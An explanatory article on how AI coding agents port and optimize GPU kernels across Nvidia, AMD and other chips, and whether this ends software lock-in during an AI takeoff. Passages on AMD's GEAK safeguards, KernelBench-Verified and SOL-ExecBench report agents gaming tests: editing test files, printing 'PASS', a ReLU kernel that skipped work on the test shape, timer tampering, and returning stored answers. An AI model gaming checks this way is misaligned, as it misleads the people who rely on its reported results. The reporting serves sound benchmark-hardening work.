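# AI coding agents, kernel porting and hardware lock-in during an AI takeoff

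## What ties AI software to one make of chip?

AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. AMD sells rival GPUs, and Google, Amazon, Meta and Huawei design their own accelerators. Every model depends on low-level code that engineers wrote for one particular chip, and making that code run correctly and fast on another chip is called porting. Porting has been slow and expensive enough that many buyers stay with the chip they have, even when a rival has better specifications. This is software lock-in, which the trade press usually calls Nvidia's "moat".

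Coding agents, language models that write, run, test and revise code over many steps with little human help, now do much of this work. If agents can rewrite the software, does anything still stop buyers from moving to a better chip at once? The answer affects how a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own development and capabilities rise much faster than before, would go. AI research uses a lot of computation, so if laboratories could change chips in days, their compute per dollar (the useful computation they get for each dollar of hardware and running costs) might jump just when extra compute mattered most.

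### From one line of code down to the chip

Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion additions and multiplications. A researcher writes it as one line in PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for building models. Several layers of software lie between that line and the chip. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, provides the language, compiler, libraries and tools that make up the lower layers for Nvidia GPUs. AMD's largely open-source counterpart is ROCm.

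| Layer | Its job | On Nvidia | On AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Turns model code into operations | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Compiler | Merges operations and generates kernels for them | Inductor, Triton | Inductor, Triton, with other settings |
| Vendor library | Supplies ready-made kernels | cuBLAS | hipBLASLt |
| Kernel source code | Spells out one operation for the chip | CUDA C++ | HIP C++ |
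| Machine code | Drives the circuits | Nvidia's instruction set | AMD's instruction sets |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL | RCCL |

The framework causes the least lock-in. A line of PyTorch code stays the same on either make of chip, and AMD (2026) tells customers in a migration guide that most moves from CUDA need no code changes. AMD has a commercial interest in saying this, but the claim is believable if the code only has to run, not run fast.

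A compiler translates code into a form closer to the machine's own. PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, merges neighbouring operations so that intermediate results don't have to go out to memory and back. It writes the merged version in Triton, a kernel language that works on both Nvidia and AMD chips, but the best settings for the Triton code differ between them. Nvidia's recent chips have a unit that fetches data in the background, so kernels there do well with four to seven stages of loading under way at once. AMD's MI350X has no such unit and does best with about two. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta and AMD moved Meta's recommendation models onto the MI350X. Even after the engineers' tuning, Inductor's kernels for transformers, the type of network behind language models, ran 30% slower than on Nvidia's comparable B200.

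Programs usually hand large matrix multiplications to the vendor's library of ready-made kernels instead. AMD's guide shows that the arguments of Nvidia's cublasSgemm call match those of AMD's hipblasSgemm one for one, so a script can do the renaming. The harder part is inside the library, which has to cut the output matrix into tiles and assign them to the chip's processors. The best way to cut the matrix depends on the chip. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, 8 processors take three rounds to work through 20 tiles, and half of them sit idle in the last round, which wastes a sixth of the chip's capacity over the three rounds. Meta's recommendation models contain thousands of matrix shapes, too many to tune one at a time, so the engineers built a formula that predicts a good tile size from the chip's cache sizes and speeds. The tile sizes it picked reached 93% of the performance of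 exhaustive tuning.

Each tile then needs a kernel. *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025) defines a kernel as a small program that loads data, performs work on it and writes the result back to memory. Programmers can write one in Triton, in C++ (the CUDA dialect for Nvidia, HIP for AMD) or in raw assembly, and each step down that list gives more control but takes more work. Code at this level depends throughout on details of the chip. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32 and the MI350X in groups of 64, so a kernel with the number 32 written into it may translate without errors and still run badly. A program already compiled for Nvidia cannot run on AMD or Intel GPUs at all, because their instruction sets differ (*HetGPU*, 2025).

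Training spreads a model over many accelerators, sometimes thousands, which constantly exchange and sum partial results. The library that handles this traffic depends on how the chips are connected. Nvidia's B200s connect through a switch at 900 gigabytes per second per GPU, while AMD's MI350Xs connect directly to one another at 538. In Meta's work, AMD's library, RCCL, at first ran at half the speed of Nvidia's, NCCL. One cause was a message format that wrote 128 bytes at a time to a chip with 64-byte cache lines, so each write split in two. Switching to 64-byte packets doubled the speed of two common exchanges, and this and other fixes narrowed the gap to 10–15%.

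### Why the chip with better specifications can be slower

Vendors advertise a chip's peak speed, but a buyer gets only the share of it that the software reaches, called attained efficiency. Hu and colleagues ran the 8,192-wide multiplication on AMD's MI355X, which has a peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second for the number format they used. They first used a method common on Nvidia chips, in which some threads fetch data while others calculate. It suits AMD poorly because the fetching threads occupy fast memory that they never calculate with. One version reached 893 trillion operations per second (36% of peak) and a better one reached 1,278 trillion (51%). When the threads took turns at both jobs, the speed rose to 1,610 trillion (64%).

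Directly translated code can run much slower. In many CUDA programs, every thread adds to one shared counter. Nvidia's chips handle these additions in a single cache, but AMD's MI350X consists of eight smaller dies that have to coordinate each addition. Zhang and colleagues found that the MI350X was over ten times slower than Nvidia's B200 when many threads competed. Having each block of 1,024 threads total its own counts and send one sum reduces about a million contended additions to about a thousand. This change made one production kernel more than four times faster, and in the most contended case the MI350X then outperformed the B200.

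*Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) makes the plausible claim that speed and cost often depend more on kernel quality than on peak hardware performance. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) describes training tests in which AMD's MI300X was generally slower than Nvidia's H100 and H200, although it equals or beats them on paper. The most extreme case is *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, an August 2026 report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which compared the cost of serving one language model at 150 tokens per second per user. Nvidia's chips would have been cheaper per token even if AMD had given its chips away, because the operator would still have to pay for power and hosting. That result applies only to that serving speed and one open-source serving program, and AMD's own serving software did better on parts of the same model.

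These rankings also change quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the MI355X matched the B200 running vLLM, a popular serving program, on one measure of performance per dollar until August 21, 2026. Updates to vLLM then put the B200 ahead, with no change to the hardware.

After patient work by Meta, AMD's MI350X averaged 101% of the B200's throughput across ten production models, with single models ranging from 82% to 130%. The comparison somewhat favors AMD, because Meta runs its B200s at 750 watts, while the standard version draws 1,000. Some of the remaining gap comes from hardware, and an agent can't close that part by porting code. Matrix multiplications still took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the AMD chip, partly because it has no circuits for the TF32 number format and has to imitate it with three multiplications in a coarser one.

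### What switching costs

Leaving a platform takes engineering time, causes delay, reduces efficiency and risks errors. Together these determine the break-even advantage, which is how much better per dollar the new chip must be for the buyer to gain by switching.

The most obvious cost of switching chips is engineers' pay. Hu and colleagues note that a handful of experts write the fastest AMD kernels in raw assembly. The cost also recurs. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, found that a working installation depended on one exact combination of software version, patches and settings, and that every upgrade meant patching, tuning and checking again.

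Delays in software may well hurt a chipmaker more than the engineers' pay does. The fastest open-source kernels for attention (the central operation of a transformer) appeared two years after Nvidia released the H100, even though Nvidia's platform is the best supported. A chip that gets good software that late has to compete with its rival's next generation. The delay can also start over with a new chip. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) point out in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that AMD's new MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, whereas Nvidia's Rubin stays close to its predecessor.

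Software moved to another make of chip runs less efficiently until it is tuned for that chip. If the new chip costs 30% less to own and run but delivers half the useful speed, each useful calculation costs 40% more.

The effect of errors is harder to estimate because they can go unnoticed. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ran more than 100,000 model variants on five accelerators and found 40 platform-specific faults. In May 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that models scored worse on various evaluations under ROCm than under CUDA, and blamed insufficient automated testing and inaccurate kernels. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (2026) therefore requires more of a port than that it runs. Its numbers are compared with the original's, the work must happen on the new chip without silently falling back to the CPU, and the original finding must still hold. Only after these checks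 does the paper consider whether training has become faster and cheaper.

Amazon ran into most of these obstacles when it tried to sell its customers on its own chips. Its cloud business, AWS, rents out Nvidia GPUs and two accelerators that Amazon designed, Trainium and Inferentia. Business Insider's *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance*, which drew on internal documents from 2024, reported that the largest AWS customers in 2023 used Trainium 0.5% as much as Nvidia's GPUs, and Inferentia 2.7% as much. CUDA came up repeatedly in the documents as the biggest roadblock. According to one document, Neuron, Amazon's counterpart to CUDA, "prevents migration from NVIDIA CUDA" in its current form. Meta and Netflix were among the companies that would not consider Trainium for training until Neuron supported a particular method of splitting a model across chips. The data company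 Snowflake trained its language model on Nvidia GPUs. Its chief executive cited familiarity with CUDA and the danger of unexpected outcomes, since any problem in a long training run can cause a costly delay. Some of AWS's largest customers declined Amazon's chips even though AWS was short of Nvidia GPUs at the time.

Performance and cost, as well as software, probably keep customers with Nvidia. Some customers told Amazon that Inferentia was behind Nvidia's GPUs on both, and Snowflake's chief executive thought Nvidia might be "years" ahead. The lock-in also weakened when the alternative improved. According to Capital Brief's *Inside Amazon's quest to build an AI chip empire*, the startup Poolside had been spending nearly $1 million a month on Nvidia chips, but moved that money to Trainium2 in October 2024 because it expected better value. A year later, Hu and colleagues still described AI-designed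 kernels as merely promising, so agents probably contributed little to the switch.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a sudden jump in compute per dollar can now be put as an argument:

1. Agents make porting cheap.
2. Porting was what held adoption back.
3. Much better hardware exists or will arrive.
4. Nothing else slows its spread.

If all four hold, buyers will move to the best available chip almost as soon as agents are good enough, and a takeoff would improve the agents quickly. If any one fails, fewer buyers will move, or they will move more slowly.

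The evidence that porting has become quick and cheap is striking but narrow. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut the time needed to port to AMD's MI355X chip from as much as 12 months to about three days. That figure covers only prompt processing for one model, the stage before it starts to answer. In The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*, the founder of the startup Infinity says his agents took about 10 hours to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip firm D-Matrix. In the same article, Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software company to Nvidia, calls verification "the biggest bottleneck". Agents clearly reduce delay and spending on engineers' pay, but it is much less settled whether they also remove the loss of efficiency and the risk of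 error.

Porting was plausibly the main obstacle, though the case for this is stronger for some chips than for others. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls software the largest practical barrier to adopting hardware other than GPUs. Amazon's documents also support this, with the reservations already given.

AMD's MI455X, the nearest candidate for much better hardware, does not appear to be a large improvement on Nvidia's Rubin. Shan and colleagues put it at 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second against Rubin's 17,500, a lead of 14%, with 50% more memory and only slightly more memory bandwidth. Such a chip could win on price. A larger improvement probably needs a different kind of machine, perhaps one that lost the "hardware lottery", researchers' term for how ideas succeed or fail depending on the chips and software already available.

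The weakest assumption seems to be that nothing else slows the spread. Shan and colleagues describe a slow production ramp for the racks that house the MI455X. Each rack needs more than 550 extra chips to clean up the signals between its GPUs and switches. Agents also add to the GPU shortage, because they need GPUs to test the kernels they write. AMD's own developers have less than a tenth of the stable test capacity that Nvidia's have.

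## How does a coding agent write or port a kernel?

Rule-based tools for translating GPU code from one make of chip to another existed before coding agents. They cost almost nothing to run and often produce a working program, but that program may be slow. Agents mainly help by making it faster.

### Translation by rule

AMD's translator, HIPIFY, turns CUDA code into HIP and comes in two versions. The simpler one, hipify-perl, searches the text for CUDA names and replaces them, so that cudaMalloc, the call that reserves memory on the GPU, becomes hipMalloc. The other, hipify-clang, parses the program into a tree that represents its grammar and applies a series of matching rules to the tree, according to AMD's *Using hipify-clang*. It handles complicated code better, but the code must compile first and the machine must have CUDA installed. A program may need few changes; HIPIFY converts 15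 references in a 512-line sample from AMD's *HIP porting guide*.

Sometimes renaming is nearly enough to get a program running. *Mixed-Precision Performance Portability of FFT-Based GPU-Accelerated Algorithms for Block-Triangular Toeplitz Matrices* (2025) describes a scientific code that used four Nvidia libraries as well as its own kernels. The simpler tool converted almost all of it, and the developers reran the tool each time they built the program for AMD. They still had to work on AMD performance separately. AMD (2026) tried a harder case, a 659-line signal-processing application with some Nvidia assembly. HIPIFY preserved up to 81% of the code, though this figure doesn't measure speed.

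According to AMD's *HIPIFY documentation*, the tool can't translate calls to a library that has no AMD equivalent, and code optimized for Nvidia's GPUs may need more work to run fast on AMD's. *Bridging the Vendor Gap* (Osborne, Naumchyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a port of Awkward Array, a library that particle physicists use for data in which every collision produces a different number of particles. One of its central kernels only copies the elements at a list of positions into a new array. The directly translated version ran on AMD, but 5 to 10 times slower. GPU threads run in lockstep groups, and AMD's groups of 64 are twice as large as Nvidia's, so a branch in the code leaves more threads waiting, and 64 scattered reads at once overload the cache.

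To recover the speed, the developers moved conditions out of the inner loop so that all 64 threads could follow the same instructions. They also fetched four numbers per read and reduced the number of variables each thread keeps. Merging two steps into one kernel usually helps on Nvidia's chips, but on AMD's it was slower than running two separate kernels. The merged kernel needed so many registers (the small, fast storage next to the arithmetic units) that fewer threads could run at once. Osborne and colleagues report that their changes brought AMD's performance level with CUDA's. However, their published benchmarks compare AMD's GPUs with CPUs, so both the loss of speed and the recovery are less well documented than the reasons for them.

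A rule-based translator can't make changes like these, because it keeps the old design when it translates the code. It also can't detect when the right design changes again. AMD's MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, as Shan and colleagues point out, which removes one mismatch with Nvidia's chips but creates a new one with kernels tuned for AMD's older chips.

Language models can also have trouble with code that is heavily tuned for another chip. *LLM-Based Porting of Optimized C++ to CUDA Through Deoptimization and Reoptimization* (2026) tests whether it helps to have the model simplify a program by removing its CPU-specific tuning before writing the GPU version. Across twelve kernels and two open-weight models, 18 cases allowed a comparison. Simplifying first gave clearly faster code in five of them, and direct translation did in three. The benefit was clearest for convolution, where good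 CPU and GPU designs differ a lot. Simplifying first is therefore worth trying, but it would be a mistake to do it every time.

### The agent's loop

A coding agent can redesign a kernel because it measures each version on the chip before it writes the next.

The agent starts from a reference implementation that already gives the right answers. It also needs to know the exact matrix sizes, number format, memory layout and target chip. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects this information by running a whole PyTorch model on example inputs and recording each operation with its inputs and outputs.

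Many agents can also consult hardware manuals, but the manuals have gaps. For example, on-chip memory is divided into banks, and threads that need the same bank at the same time have to wait their turn. *HipKittens* (Hazy Research, 2025) reports that AMD's manual leaves out critical details about how to avoid these conflicts. An attention kernel in the programming language Mojo had such conflicts on AMD's MI355X and reached only half of peak performance. An agent has to discover undocumented behavior by experiment, as a human engineer would.

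Next the agent proposes a design that sets the tile size, how the threads share the work and which data stays on the chip. It then writes the code and compiles it. Kernel Forge sends compiler errors and crashes back to the language model, which gets a limited number of attempts to fix them.

Once the kernel runs, the harness (the ordinary software around the language model) compares its outputs with the reference's. The outputs need to match only approximately, because computers round after each addition, and a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order gets slightly different results. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) defines a kernel *P* as correct if *P*(*x*) ≈ *K*(*x*) for every permitted input *x*, where *K* is the reference and ≈ allows a small, fixed error.

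No set of tests can cover every input, so the choice of inputs matters. Costa and colleagues generate random inputs that are likely to cause overflow or a loss of precision. Kernel Forge uses inputs recorded from the real model, and Brodsky and colleagues acknowledge that a kernel can pass on these and still be wrong on others. Random stress tests and recorded inputs probably catch different mistakes, so a careful port would use both.

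The harness then times the correct kernels on the device, and a profiler shows where the time went. If the arithmetic units mostly waited for data, the agent might enlarge the tiles or start loading data earlier. If threads mostly waited for one another, it might remove some synchronization points. It revises the code and repeats the process until its budget runs out.

The tests also need protection from the agent, since a language model told to raise a score may find a way to do so without writing a faster kernel. Shan and colleagues describe several safeguards in AMD's tools. One discards any changes the agent makes to the test files. Another looks for code that simply prints "PASS", and a list of banned libraries stops an agent from passing off a ready-made kernel as its own. AMD also had to fix an accidental fault that made its system time the original kernel instead of the agent's new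 one. Shan and colleagues conclude that writing a kernel is now easier than knowing whether to trust the measured speedup.

### Choosing which version to revise

The simplest agents keep revising their latest version of the kernel, so a poor early choice can spoil every later version. Better systems work on several versions and need a rule for choosing among them.

Beam search keeps the best few versions after each round. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes a system that is effectively a beam search of width one. Several agents try different changes in separate copies of the code, and the best verified result becomes everyone's starting point for the next round. Keeping only one version uses less compute than keeping several, but it discards designs that are slow now and would have become fast after two more changes.

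Evolutionary search keeps a more varied population of kernels and produces new versions by altering or combining old ones. Yu and colleagues give the example of GPU Kernel Scientist, which evolves HIP kernels for AMD's accelerators.

Kernel Forge uses tree search. Every correct kernel becomes a node in a tree, with its revisions as branches, and slower kernels stay in the tree. To choose a branch, the system calculates a score for each one and follows the lowest:

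score = *L* − √(ln *N*ₚ / *N*)

Here *L* is the best running time found anywhere in the branch, *N* is the number of times the system has visited the branch, and *N*ₚ is the number of times it has visited the parent. Suppose it has visited the parent 20 times. One branch has reached 1.0 milliseconds after 17 visits and scores 0.58. Another has reached only 1.3 milliseconds, but after 3 visits, and scores 0.30. The system picks the lower score, so it tries the slower but less explored branch next. With 50 attempts per kernel, this method produced kernels up to 2.83 times as fast as PyTorch's standard mode, which is a fairly easy baseline to beat.

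Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes many kernels during training, and rewards for those that compile, give correct results and run fast make it more likely to write similar code. A revision that gains nothing by itself may make a later improvement possible. Kevin, one of the systems Yu and colleagues describe, is therefore trained over several rounds of revision, with credit for a good result shared among them. This training takes much more computation at the start than a search does, but the model may then need fewer attempts on each new kernel.

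### A tile that does not fit

Matrix multiplication illustrates a decision an agent faces when it ports a kernel to a chip with less on-chip memory. Suppose the original kernel calculates the output in tiles of 128×128 numbers. Each tile needs 128 rows of the first matrix and 128 columns of the second, which the kernel loads in slices 64 numbers deep. Each slice has 128 × 64 = 8,192 numbers and takes up 16 KB in a 16-bit format, so a pair of slices, one from each matrix, takes up 32 KB. The kernel reserves on-chip memory for three pairs, or 96 KB, so that it can calculate with one pair while the next two load.

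The kernel's three stages need 96 KB of on-chip memory. If the new chip has only 64 KB per processor, the kernel can't run on it unchanged, but the agent has at least three ways to make it fit.

| Tile | Slice depth | Stages | Memory needed | Operations per byte loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128×128 | 64 | 3 | 96 KB (too much) | 64 |
| 128×128 | 64 | 2 | 64 KB | 64 |
| 128×128 | 32 | 3 | 48 KB | 64 |
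| 64×64 | 64 | 3 | 48 KB | 32 |

With two stages, the kernel fills the memory completely and has less time to hide a slow load. Thinner slices leave room for three stages, but the kernel has to run twice as many loop iterations, and its threads may spend more time synchronizing.

A smaller tile has a different drawback, which is that it performs fewer operations per byte loaded, as the last column shows. For a slice of depth *k*, an *m*×*n* tile performs 2*mnk* operations, because each pair of numbers needs one multiplication and one addition. It loads *k*(*m* + *n*) numbers of 2 bytes each. That gives *mn*/(*m* + *n*) operations per byte, which is 64 for the large tile and 32 for the small one, because the small tile uses each number it loads half as often.

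Whether this slows the kernel depends on how quickly the chip can load data. Imagine a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second and loads 20 trillion bytes per second into its on-chip memory. To stay busy, it must perform an average of 50 operations per byte loaded. With the large tile, an 8,192-wide multiplication loads about 17 gigabytes. The arithmetic takes longer than the loading, so the job takes 1.1 milliseconds. With the small tile, it loads 34 gigabytes, which takes 1.7 milliseconds, and the chip reaches at most 64% of its peak speed. If the chip could load data twice as fast, the small tile would be no slower than the large one.

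In practice, agents have made tiles both larger and smaller. On Nvidia's B200, the agent that Costa and colleagues built merged two 64-row tiles of an attention kernel into one of 128 rows, so that each block of data it loaded served twice as many queries. AMD's agent split the 128-token blocks in an attention kernel for the language model MiniMax M3 into smaller pieces that suit AMD's matrix units better. A formula like the one above can rule out bad tile sizes, but the agent still has to time the rest.

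### GEAK and Hyperloom

AMD uses its agent, GEAK, on software that customers run. The first version wrote single kernels in Triton, and *GEAK* (2025) reports that at most 63% of them were correct. The version in *GEAK v4* (2026) can, for example, look for ways to speed up a whole language model running on vLLM.

AMD's *GEAK* describes an ordinary program that sets the budget, starts the agents, runs the checks and decides when to stop. The program calls on language models only where the work needs judgment. In each round, one agent plans two or three different approaches, and specialist agents pursue them in separate copies of the code. Another agent then applies each change to a clean copy and measures it again, because GEAK never accepts a specialist's own report of a speedup. A further agent tries to combine the changes that passed.

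GEAK chooses its targets by multiplying a kernel's share of GPU time by the speedup that seems achievable. If a kernel takes up 2% of the time, making it five times as fast reduces the model's total GPU time by only 1.6%. If a matrix multiplication takes up 60% of the time, making it just 1.15 times as fast reduces the total by almost 8%. Before writing new code, GEAK also tries easier changes, such as different settings or another ready-made library.

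After a kernel passes its own test, GEAK installs it in the running system, confirms that the system uses it, checks that the model's outputs still match, and compares the whole model's speed with and without it. If the model gets no faster, GEAK rejects the kernel. The whole model's speed is a much better test of economic value than a single kernel's speed, because operators pay for the model's total running time.

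In AMD's own tests, the throughput of MiniMax M3 rose 42%, from 1,184 to 1,683 tokens per second, and the typical wait for the first token fell by half. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gained 60% and 96%. AMD presents these as results for particular workloads. The tests also compare newer software with older software on the same AMD chips, so part of the gain may reflect how poor the earlier kernels were. In an outside account, Shan and colleagues report somewhat smaller gains. They found a verified whole-model gain of about 22% in GEAK's own notes, along with an entry recording that GEAK could not get another type of kernel much beyond 1.1 times its original speed.

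The structure around the language model seems to matter a lot. On a set of kernels that engineers had already tuned, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code achieved an average speedup of 1.09 times on its own, while GEAK, which runs on Claude Code, achieved 1.33 times. In a related test, more time also helped, raising the average speedup from 1.30 times after 47 minutes to 1.51 times after 104 minutes.

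AMD has made GEAK part of a larger system called Hyperloom. AMD's *Hyperloom* reports that the system cuts the work of optimizing a model from weeks to hours. AMD's *Hyperloom optimization loop* (2026) describes how it first measures the model's speed. If the model won't start or gives inaccurate answers, Hyperloom tries increasingly extensive repairs, starting with changing a setting, then patching the source code or installing other software, and finally compiling a component from scratch. A repair counts only if the actual model then launches and passes a basic correctness check. A repair for inaccurate answers must also restore accuracy to the required level.

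Hyperloom then searches the settings, hands the kernels to GEAK and tests the result under different loads and text lengths. Each time it keeps a change in settings or source code, it measures the model again with all accepted changes in place. This avoids the common error of adding up separate gains. Two changes that each save 10% may save much less than 20% together if they remove the same delay.

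According to StorageReview, AMD says that the toolset containing Hyperloom makes inference (running a trained model) 3.3 times as fast on average as the earlier ROCm 7 on equivalent hardware. If that holds for typical customers, they would lose much less efficiency by choosing AMD. One reason for caution is that Hyperloom takes its performance target from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. SemiAnalysis welcomes this because the work should improve open-source software for everyone, but agents that optimize for a benchmark may produce software that suits it better than other workloads.

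### Replacing the compiler

The agents above mostly rely on a compiler. A good compiler is expensive to build and has to change with every new generation of hardware. Costa and colleagues asked whether a language model could do much of the compiler's job.

Triton's compiler normally translates a kernel through several intermediate languages, using hand-written rules at each stage, into PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language. In the new system, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reads the Triton code and writes PTX directly. The harness fixes the matrix sizes, the number of threads and the target GPU, so the agent only has to translate. After each test, the agent identifies the main bottleneck and plans a fix, which several subagents independently try to implement. The best correct version goes into the next round.

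Costa and colleagues tested twelve common kernels on three generations of Nvidia GPUs (the L40S, H100 and B200). On the B200, they also tested ten kernels from recent research. They first optimized the Triton versions and searched for their best settings, so that the agent's kernels would be compared with a strong baseline.

| Kernel | Speed relative to tuned Triton |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ReLU, SiLU and SwiGLU | Within about 1% |
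| Softmax | 1.08–1.29× |
| Convolution | 1.17–2.23× |
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 0.83× on the H100, about equal on the others |
| Matrix multiplication, 8-bit | 1.61× on the H100, 1.15× on the L40S, about equal on the B200 |
| FlashAttention, on the B200 | 1.37× |
| BitDelta, on the B200 | 3.34× |

Simple kernels leave little to improve because memory speed limits them however they are written. The large gains came from reorganizing the work in ways that Triton's compiler does not attempt. BitDelta, for example, stores each weight as a single bit representing +1 or −1. Triton unpacks the bit, calculates 2*b* − 1 and converts the result to a 16-bit number. Because +1 and −1 differ only in their sign bit, the agent moved the stored bit straight into that position and got two finished weights from one instruction.

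Five attempts at FlashAttention produced kernels that ran at 1.08 to 1.37 times Triton's speed, with an average of 1.24. The table shows the best of the five. The worst result, 17% slower than Triton, was for 16-bit matrix multiplication on the H100, which is one of the most important kernels on one of the most widely used chips.

The agent probably did more than recite code from its training data. It correctly translated random 150-line kernels that implement no known algorithm. When a kernel's name and code matched one function but its comments asked for another, the agent followed the code. The ability is new. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 reached 73% of Triton's speed, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 97%, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to match Triton.

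Simple kernels generally cost less than $1.50 in model fees, while convolutions and matrix multiplications cost roughly $5 to $12. Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds for almost nothing, but the agent's fees are a one-time cost. If attention takes up 10% of a GPU's time and the GPU costs $3 an hour, a $15 search that makes attention 1.24 times as fast saves about 6 cents per GPU-hour. The savings would cover the search after about 260 hours on one GPU, or 16 minutes on a thousand. Each kernel works only for fixed matrix sizes, but even a thousand sizes at $12 each would cost $12,000, a small sum for a company that runs thousands of GPUs.

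Correctness is a more serious obstacle than cost. Costa and colleagues also tried Volta, a program that can prove that two kernels perform the same calculation. The original Volta did not support many of the newest GPU instructions, and when the agent had to avoid them, its matrix multiplication fell from 1.03 to 0.24 times Triton's speed. An extended Volta could verify the unrestricted code for ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten recent ones. The extension increased the code that users must trust from 42,000 lines to 60,000, and its developers do not claim that it is error-free. Volta also treats numbers as exact, so a proof does not rule out rounding errors.

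Costa and colleagues expect the method to be most useful for new or poorly supported chips, where it could be much cheaper than building an optimizing compiler. That is plausible, but they tested it only on Nvidia chips, for which the agent had a detailed public manual, a mature profiler and Nvidia's own assembler to turn PTX into machine code. The maker of a new chip would still have to provide a similar manual and tools, and the model's training data would include far less code for that chip.

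## How good are agent-written kernels on well-known GPUs?

On Nvidia's GPUs, the best coding agents of late 2026 write individual kernels that often match or beat the ones experts maintain. They do worse on plain matrix multiplication and on kernels that have to handle many input sizes. The evidence for AMD's GPUs is thinner and comes from older language models.

### What the scores measure

The most basic measure is the share of kernels that are correct. *KernelBench* (2025), the first large benchmark for AI-written kernels, also measures speed. Its main measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which a kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as a baseline, so *p* = 1 requires a correct kernel that is faster than the baseline.

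A speedup means little unless the reader knows the baseline. Suppose an operation takes 20 milliseconds in plain PyTorch and 2 milliseconds in an expert's library, and the chip could do it in 1 millisecond at best. An agent writes a kernel that takes 4 milliseconds. That is 5 times as fast as PyTorch but half as fast as the library, so anyone who already uses the library would gain nothing. The kernel's attained efficiency is only 25%.

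Nvidia's benchmark therefore brings in the hardware limit, or "speed of light". To estimate it, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, divide the operation's arithmetic by the chip's peak speed, divide the data it has to move by the memory bandwidth, and take the longer of the two times. If *L* is this limit, *B* the baseline's time and *K* the kernel's time, the score is:

score = (*B* − *L*) / ((*K* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*))

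A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. This score is better than a bare speedup, but it still depends on the baseline. The 4-millisecond kernel scores 0.86 against plain PyTorch and 0.25 against the expert's library.

Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation in their benchmark between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. A kernel could be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than 10 times as long as the limit.

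### KernelBench and its repair

KernelBench's 250 main tasks consist of 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations that a good programmer would fuse into fewer kernels, and 50 whole networks. When it launched in February 2025, language models got one attempt per task, and their kernels beat PyTorch on an Nvidia L40S for fewer than 20% of the tasks on average. By the end of that year, the agent system in PyTorch's *KernelFalcon* had produced correct kernels for all 250.

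As the models improved, they also got better at exploiting weak tests. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found two serious faults in KernelBench. One was that its baseline ran PyTorch in the default 32-bit mode, which leaves the GPU's fastest matrix circuits idle. A single line of code turns them on by switching to the TF32 number format, so a kernel that did little else could look like a large improvement.

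The other fault was that the random test inputs were never negative. The ReLU operation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it has no effect on these inputs. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the exact shape used in the test. The kernel passed with an apparent speedup of 374 times.

In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues published results with TF32 switched on in the PyTorch baseline and with extra tests on enlarged, shrunken and negated inputs. Seven language models each made five attempts per task on an Nvidia H200, without feedback. With both changes, the average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 times to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. On fused chains, the fairer baseline caused nearly all of the drop, cutting the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88. The stricter tests mattered more on single operations,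 where shortcuts are easiest to find, and alone cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

Other researchers had already tried to repair the benchmark. A 2025 audit found that KernelBench overestimated correctness on single operations by 31%. robust-kbench, also from 2025, checks kernels in more settings and with more input shapes. Zhang and colleagues point out that varying the shape doesn't catch the ReLU shortcut, because the kernel does the real computation whenever the shape differs from the test's. Their own tests are also incomplete, because they vary the values but not the shapes. A thorough check would need to vary both.

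At least some of the early gains were real. In a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, GPT-5.5 still averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on fused chains. That format is also closer to how current language models run. However, the comparison used PyTorch without its compiler. PyTorch with the compiler would have been harder to beat on fused chains and whole networks.

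The test also gave the models no chance to revise their code, so its results are weak evidence about agents. Zhang and colleagues expect feedback to improve correctness and speed, and cite CUDA Agent, a 2026 system whose developers used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a language model to write kernels. But researchers have mostly tested such specially trained models on KernelBench, and Zhang and colleagues think many results obtained under the original rules would be quite different under theirs.

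### SOL-ExecBench

Nvidia released the SOL-ExecBench benchmark in March 2026. Its 235 problems come from 124 AI models and run on the B200. They consist of 94 single operations, 82 fused kernels, 33 kernels in low-precision formats, and 26 kernels from software that serves language models.

Nvidia first ran its own agents on the problems, allowing them only PyTorch and standard Python packages. Their median score against the plain PyTorch reference was 0.732. The checks rejected 14.5% of the submissions for gaming the test. Most often, the agent had calculated in a lower precision than the problem allowed. Other submissions tampered with the timer, hid work from it or returned a stored answer.

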